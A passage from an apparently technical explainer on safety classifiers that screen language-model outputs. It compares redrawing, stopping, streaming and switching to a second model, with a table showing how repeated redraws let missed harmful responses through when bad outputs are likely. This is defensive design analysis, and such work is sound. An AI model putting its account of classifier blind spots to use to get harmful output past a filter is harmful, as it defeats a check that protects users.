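Redrawing until a response passes is rejection sampling from the classifier's hard target. If the service instead stops when a response fails, but checks the whole response before showing it, the responses that get through also follow the hard target, and the others become refusals. A user who keeps pressing "try again" is then doing rejection sampling by hand. If the service shows words as the model writes them and stops partway, users also see the beginnings of rejected responses. In the toy case, they would see A and B equally often as the first word.

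Passing the request to another model π1 produces the mixture

α · π*(y|x) + (1 − α) · π1(y|x)

where α is the acceptance rate. This equals the posterior only if π1 does. If the second model in the toy case always writes "A, safe ending", 85% of all texts start with A instead of 75%. The difference is negligible when the classifier rarely fires, but on a prompt where it nearly always fires, almost every answer comes from the second model.

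For safety, sampling the posterior can be the wrong aim. Take the classifier from the earlier example, which detects 90% of bad responses and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable ones, and suppose that the second model is always safe:

| Bad responses from the base model | Bad output if the service stops or switches model | Bad output if it redraws |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 9.3% |
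| 99% | 9.9% | 91.0% |

In the last row, nearly everything the model writes is bad, so repeated draws mostly end with a bad response that the classifier has missed. Stopping after the first flagged response avoids this because the classifier checks only one response. Redrawing is reasonable when a flagged response is likely to be bad luck, such as a stray insult in answer to a harmless question. When the prompt makes harmful responses likely, stopping or using a safer model is safer, and the service should also limit how often a user can try again.
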